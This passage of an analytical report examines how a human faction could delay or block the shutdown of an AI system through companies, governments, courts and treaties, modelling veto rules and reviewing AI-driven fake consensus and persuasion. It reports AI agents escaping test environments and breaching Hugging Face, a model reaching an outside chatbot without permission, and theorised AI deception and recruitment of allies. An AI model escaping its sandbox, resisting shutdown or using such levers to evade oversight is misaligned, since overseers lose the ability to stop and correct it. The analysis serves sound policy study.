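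Rost objects that these laws settle a scientific question permanently. None of the bills he reviewed has an expiry date or requires legislators to look at new evidence. He cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate put the likelihood of AI systems having inner experiences of some kind within ten years at 25 to 30 percent. The Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged Utah's law in court, arguing that it violates the separation of powers.

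In a dispute over a shutdown, these laws would mainly stop an AI system from suing in its own name to stay on. Its owner could still sue to protect it as valuable property, and its human supporters would keep their votes, money and any offices they held.

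## Could a pro-AI faction give an AI system political cover or stop its shutdown?

A pro-AI faction could delay or even block a shutdown if the decision required an ally's consent. It would have little chance of stopping one through numbers alone. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their most advanced work, and a US government order led Anthropic to take two models offline, all without consulting users. President Trump provided the most powerful political cover for continuing, arguing that the United States had to beat China.

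### Who would make the decision?

A company, a government, a court or a group of states might decide to stop an AI system. Who can refuse, and how much time they need, depends on who makes the decision.

| Who decides | Who must agree | Who can delay | Likely speed | How a faction could intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company leadership | Usually the chief executive, sometimes the board | Executives, reviewers, investors, staff who carry out the decision | Hours or days | Hold one of these positions, or persuade someone who does |
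| Government | The official with the legal power and, in practice, the head of government | Advisers, other agencies, the company | Hours if the power exists, months if it needs a new law | Hold an office, or give an official political cover |
| Court | One judge, then perhaps an appeal panel | Either side, through motions and appeals | Days or weeks for a temporary ruling, months for a final one | Bring or fund a lawsuit |
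| Agreement between states | Every state whose participation matters | Any government or legislature that has to approve it | Months or years | Hold the balance in one country, or campaign there |

Institutional positions are useful to a faction in every row. Mass action takes time to organise, so it suits a long treaty debate better than an emergency. Persuading individuals could work if only a few people decide. A change in conventions would act indirectly, by making it more or less respectable to defend the system.

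### Decisions inside a company

A chief executive can usually suspend a system without asking anyone outside the company. Colleagues can still delay the decision by asking for another test, an estimate of the lost revenue or a board meeting. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes an internal safety group that may review decisions about whether a model can move to the next stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that may oversee those decisions. One member of such a group who is sympathetic to the system could have more influence than thousands of protesting users.

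The companies' own pauses followed a series of security incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. In September, an OpenAI model that should have had no internet access got answers from an outside chatbot. According to cash.ch's *Nach Hacks*, OpenAI then stopped training its most capable models for eleven days and restarted on 1 October. It also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic said in August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

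These pauses show that companies can act against their commercial interests. But the pauses interrupted training and internal work or postponed a release, which was easier than withdrawing a product because customers did not lose a model they already relied on.

A company that stops alone also puts itself at a disadvantage that it would avoid if its rivals stopped too. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, describes a staff meeting at which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a pause with rival companies. If the rivals refuse, even an executive with no sympathy for AI can argue for keeping a system running, on the grounds that a pause would only hand the market to a less careful company.

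### Orders from a government

In June 2026, the US government showed how fast it could restrict a commercial model. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order did not require a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes, but Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to ensure it complied.

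Anthropic complied with the order but thought it was a mistake. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that one narrow way around the model's safeguards did not justify recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

So a very large user base did not protect the model. But its users had little time to become attached to it. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, date Fable 5's public release to 9 June, three days before the order. Customers could also still use Anthropic's other models.

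The models came back because Anthropic bargained with officials. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, and in exchange, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, the company agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity.

Export controls were an awkward tool for this purpose, and some legislators want to give the government direct power to shut down AI systems. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a large AI company to shut down a system after certain incidents. These include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, and interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down. The Secretary would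 have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their consent.

The bill gives opponents few ways to delay an order. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. Only the company could use the bill's procedure to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. Users who wanted the system back would have to persuade the company to act or find another legal basis for a lawsuit.

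Enforcement is a weaker point. A company that disobeyed an emergency order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day, but only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. Anthropic's revenue in May was running at more than $47 billion a year, or about $129 million a day. A company that size could afford the fine for a while, although the government could also take it to court.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed a similar power in November. Officials could halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of it. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the order would take effect before a court reviewed it, but officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. A faction could therefore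 campaign for a milder restriction or an early restart, which are both easier to defend than letting a dangerous system run.

The state cannot use this power until the legislature creates it. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the next governor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly in January. Until a law passes, the faction's job is much easier because it only has to stop or weaken a bill.

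Officials also need to know that something has gone wrong. California's current law, as published on the legal database CounselStack, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Newsom's advisers recommended cutting the 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. An executive who took all 15 days to report an incident could delay a shutdown longer than most protests would.

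### What a court could do

Anthropic's other dispute with the government shows how long courts can take. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the Defense Department declared the company a supply-chain risk. Harris and Cho report that Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. In one case, a California judge temporarily blocked one version of the declaration 17 days later and permanently blocked it in August. In the other, an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate version on 25 September, 200 days after Anthropic filed.

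Those cases were about whether the government and its contractors could use Anthropic's products, so neither court decided whether to shut down an AI system. But they show that one judge can suspend a government decision within weeks, and that a company can win in one court and lose in another.

A slow court helps the faction only if the system keeps running during the case, as it would if the government had to win a lawsuit before stopping it. Under the federal bill and the California proposal, a shutdown order would take effect immediately, so the system would stay off in the meantime. A faction with good lawyers would do better to try to shape the rule on when orders take effect before an emergency than to wait for one.

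Litigation can also work against AI companies. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI to hold it liable for cyberattacks its agents carried out. A company that faces large damages may withdraw a system before a judge orders it to.

### When states have to agree

A government can act alone against a company within its reach. It needs other states to cooperate if copies of a system run abroad, or if it wants to stop everyone from building similar systems. Any of those states can refuse, and some may do so to gain an advantage while others stop.

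Even an urgent treaty takes time. After years of failed talks, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union took less than two weeks to negotiate the final text of the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests. The treaty took effect more than two months after they signed it. In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two thirds of the senators who vote, so 34 of the 100 can always block one. A president can sometimes avoid the Senate vote by signing an executive agreement, but a later president can usually withdraw from it.

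In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, which lets them warn each other but does not oblige either to stop anything. According to Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives*, Trump said he had been reluctant to cooperate even that far: "Why would I want to do anything?" A faction that wanted to prevent an international shutdown would not have needed to push for a weaker agreement.

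### How the rules change the odds

The following example is illustrative, and its probabilities are not estimates for real institutions. Suppose that five bodies must all consent to a shutdown and that each refuses with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The shutdown goes ahead with probability

0.9⁵ = 0.59.

Now suppose that any one of the five can order the shutdown, and that each fails to act with probability 0.5. The shutdown fails only if all five do nothing, so it goes ahead with probability

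1 − 0.5⁵ = 0.97.

These bodies are much less willing to act than the ones in the first case, yet a shutdown is far more likely. The rules can therefore matter more than how many people in each body support the faction.

In reality the bodies' choices would be correlated, because they would read the same intelligence reports, worry about the same economic losses and perhaps answer to the same president. The table also includes a rule requiring consent from any three of the five bodies, and shows what happens if all five sometimes or always make the same choice.

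| Situation | All five must consent (each refuses 10 percent of the time) | Three must consent (each refuses 10 percent of the time) | Any one can order it (each fails to act 50 percent of the time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent choices | 59 percent | 99 percent | 97 percent |
| Identical choices half the time, independent otherwise | 75 percent | 95 percent | 73 percent |
| Identical choices every time | 90 percent | 90 percent | 50 percent |
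| Independent choices, but the faction controls one body | 0 percent | 95 percent | 94 percent |

If the bodies' decisions are correlated, a shutdown is more likely when all of them must consent, because their refusals happen together instead of on separate occasions. It is less likely when any one of them can order it, because the extra bodies are no longer independent safeguards. Five agencies that all take advice from one expert, or from the AI system they are supposed to judge, provide little more protection than one.

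The last row shows the effect of one committed ally. The ally can stop the shutdown indefinitely if everyone must consent, but barely changes the odds under the other rules. Even an ally who only raises one body's chance of refusing from 10 to 50 percent lowers the first figure from 59 to 33 percent.

Supporters of a shutdown can usually try again after a refusal. If each attempt has a 59 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, there is a 93 percent chance that at least one of three succeeds. Real attempts aren't independent, since someone who refused once may well refuse again, but new evidence of harm could change their mind. Many vetoes would therefore only delay a shutdown.

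Stopping one company's system is closer to the rule that any one body can act alone, since the chief executive can do it and a federal official could under the proposed law. Stopping every system of the same kind is closer to requiring everyone's consent, because any company or state that refuses can continue. So a small faction would find it much easier to keep AI development going somewhere in the world than to save a particular system.

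### Where political cover came from in 2026

Trump gave AI companies cover to continue when some of their own leaders wanted to slow down. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading companies to slow development, and Altman and Elon Musk backed him. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reports that Trump replied two days later that whoever wins with AI wins. He later said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". At the end of the month, he promised never to "stifle" the technology and called its development a contest with no second place.

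On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal and external reviews. Business Standard's *Trump, top tech firms sign accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) quotes him saying the companies "understand that they have to self-police". Self-policing makes company leaders more important, because they decide whether to stop unless an official intervenes. It also makes it easy for an official who does nothing to say that the companies are dealing with it.

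People who were attached to chatbots, or who thought AI systems deserved rights, had no visible part in this. Trump's reasons were economic growth and national power, which many voters also care about. He was allied with companies that opposed limits, but there is no sign that he sided with AI systems against people. A faction that wanted to keep a harmful system running could repeat his arguments and hide its own motives.

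The president was not a dependable ally either. His administration had imposed the June restrictions on Anthropic, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 under pressure from the same officials, according to Fortune (2026). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the administration's unpublished framework for AI models a de facto licensing system. The president could reject limits in public while his officials decided case by case which models companies could release. Voters rarely see such decisions, which favour whoever has access to the officials.

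Political cover also helped companies slow down. A chief executive can cite an embarrassing security breach as the reason for a pause, and doesn't look weak if rivals pause too. OpenAI stopped training in September even though the president opposed a slowdown, so his support for AI did not force companies to carry on. It mainly reduced the chance that the government would stop a company that wanted to continue.

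### Could a few allies or a short delay be enough?

Some writers on AI risk expect a dangerous system to have human help. Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argues that AI systems no smarter than people could overpower humanity if enough of them worked together. He thinks they might recruit human allies through deception, threats or a sincere promise to treat them well. Such allies would be useful because people still own property, sign contracts and hold offices. Karnofsky presents this as a possibility and reports no evidence that many people would accept the offer.

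An AI system's allies may not know they are helping it. *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, has two endings. In one, a small oversight committee sees evidence that a company's most advanced AI system has been deceptive. No one on the committee wants AI to take over, but they keep using the system for a respectable reason: a Chinese rival is only months behind.

Buck Shlegeris (2024), who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubted that catching an AI trying to escape would persuade its developer to turn it off, because some colleagues would call the evidence ambiguous and the company would lose a great deal by stopping. The events of 2026 only partly support his view. OpenAI stopped training after its agents escaped from their test environments, but it resumed once it had improved its security, and it continued to develop more capable systems.

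How much harm a delay does depends on how quickly the danger grows. A ten-day delay adds ten days' damage if the system does the same damage every day, but if the damage doubles daily, it is about a thousand times greater at the end of the delay than at the start. Delay could also give a system time to become harder to replace or to spread beyond the reach of the body deciding whether to shut it down. In those cases, an ally who only asked for another week of study might do as much harm as one who refused a shutdown outright.

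Another argument is that economic dependence on AI would make a shutdown difficult even without a pro-AI faction. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a world that relies on AI systems whose goals slowly diverge from what people want. People keep getting richer for a while, so they disagree about whether anything is wrong, and attempts to fix the problem threaten systems that everyone uses. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument to politics. Governments now need citizens to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials. If AI takes over most of these roles, governments have less reason to listen to citizens who want it turned off.

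A hospital manager who opposes a sudden shutdown because patients would die may have the same effect as a member of a pro-AI faction. The kill-switch bill already lists disruption to critical infrastructure and the use of backup systems as things for officials to consider. The suspension of Fable 5 doesn't test whether dependence makes a shutdown harder, because the model was three days old and businesses had not had time to depend on it. Turning off a system that had run hospitals and payrolls for five years would be much harder.

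### Why allies might not help

Visible harm could unite the system's opponents. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) discusses how smaller accidents might serve as warning shots and lead people to correct their mistakes before a catastrophe, but doesn't assume the corrections would be enough. In models of committed minorities, the larger determined group also has an advantage, and a harmful AI system would tend to create determined opponents.

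Incidents in 2026 led to company pauses and proposals for new laws, but their effect is easy to exaggerate. The kill-switch bill's two sponsors, a Democrat and a Republican, cited the Hugging Face breach when they announced the bill, but the draft was dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach (Virtualization Review, 2026). Trump's position did not change after the incidents, and the heads of Nvidia and Meta played down fears of runaway AI. More serious harm, with identifiable victims, might produce more agreement.

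Stigma would also hurt open supporters. People tend not to agree publicly with a group they despise, and a politician who sided with a machine that had killed people would probably lose votes. But the stigma would fall mainly on those who admitted that they wanted to protect the AI. An ally who talked about China, jobs, patients or fair procedure might avoid it entirely. Such opposition can be respectable. When Anthropic objected to the June order, it said that it supported a government power to block unsafe models under a fair legal process.

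A sufficiently capable AI might not need a human faction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superhuman system would hide its intentions until people could no longer stop it. Politics would then be irrelevant by the time anyone proposed a shutdown. Human leaders might also need less support. Anyone seizing power today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, but *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI systems able to do their work would let a leader seize power with the help of very few people.

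If these arguments are right, human allies matter most to AI systems of intermediate ability, which are capable enough to be dangerous but still depend on people to run data centres, pay bills and leave them switched on. Weaker systems are easy to turn off, and much stronger ones may not need permission to keep running. During the intermediate period, a few executives and officials could be more useful to a system than a million sympathisers. Nobody knows how long that period would last.

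### Could AI fake a movement?

A small faction could use AI to look larger. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues describe groups of AI agents that keep consistent identities, remember earlier conversations, vary what they write and coordinate with little human supervision. Older bots were often easy to detect because they posted identical messages. A swarm could create what the paper calls a synthetic consensus, the false appearance that many independent people agree. The paper is a warning based on existing capabilities and earlier influence campaigns, and it does not measure how much a swarm would change opinion.

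Fake public support is older than modern AI. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on whether to repeal its rules on equal treatment of internet traffic. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them for repeal, and one student had submitted 7.7 million against it. The commission repealed the rules, which its chairman had wanted from the start. The comments may have given him cover without changing his decision.

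Officials can have trouble recognising machine-written messages. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner (2023) sent about 32,000 emails to 7,132 American state legislators, some written by students and others by GPT-3, an early language model. The response rate for the AI's emails was less than two percentage points lower than for the students'. But a reply doesn't mean the legislator changed a vote, and offices can check whether a writer lives in the district.

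Opinion polls could correct a false impression, but AI can contaminate them too. Sean Westwood (2025) built an AI respondent that passed 99.8 percent of the attention checks in online surveys. He calculated that 10 to 52 fake answers would have been enough to change which candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 election.

Those polls were nearly tied, so very few fake answers could change the leader. With a fringe faction, a swarm could make it look like a sizeable minority much more easily than a majority. If 30 people in a poll of 1,000 support the faction, 78 additional fake respondents would raise its apparent support to 10 percent, but raising it to half would take 940. Polls that recruit people at random by post or telephone would be harder to infiltrate than online panels that anyone can join.

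### Could AI persuade real people instead?

AI might also win real supporters. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27 percent more so. The most persuasive models used many factual claims, but the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

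Newer AI systems appear to be more persuasive than professionals. Hackenburg and others reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), a preprint, that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations show that people did more than change an answer on a questionnaire.

Effects are smaller on subjects where people have strong loyalties. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had Americans talk to an AI that supported a candidate in the 2024 presidential election. The chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, the shifts were about 10 points. A 4-point shift could decide a close election but would leave an unpopular faction far from a majority.

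People in these experiments had also agreed to take part and pay attention. Outside an experiment, someone who distrusts AI can end the chat, and opponents can use AI to make their own case. People who already confide in a chatbot every day are easier to reach. If a system encouraged a few thousand of them to call their representatives, the callers would be real voters with sincere opinions, so checks for fake accounts would not catch them.

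### Which findings could fake supporters exploit?

A faction could most easily exploit the results of the tipping experiments, because players could not tell who was committed, and the committed minority in Ye and colleagues' experiment was made up entirely of bots. A faction would need 1,000 fake accounts to make up a quarter of an online forum with 3,000 real members. Those accounts might change what members say about AI, but they would not change who decides on a shutdown.

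Fake supporters could also exploit some of the findings on minority influence. A false ally might encourage a real sympathiser to speak up, as one dissenter made it easier for Asch's students to resist a wrong majority. But under Latané and Wolf's rough square-root rule, a hundred times as many accounts would have only ten times the influence. If the fake supporters were discovered, the public would have a ready explanation for the faction's apparent support, and its genuine members might be discredited.

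Only real people count toward the 3.5 percent figure. Bots cannot fill a square, walk out of a factory or be related to the soldiers ordered to shoot. AI could help organisers reach potential protesters, but those people would still have to accept the risk and leave home.

Institutional power also depends on real people, at least as long as the law reserves votes and offices for humans. Fake accounts can't vote on a company's board or sign a shutdown order, but they can mislead the director or minister who does, particularly one who already wants a reason to wait. An official could remove much of that political cover by checking incoming messages against a voter list and a well-designed poll, but this would take time.
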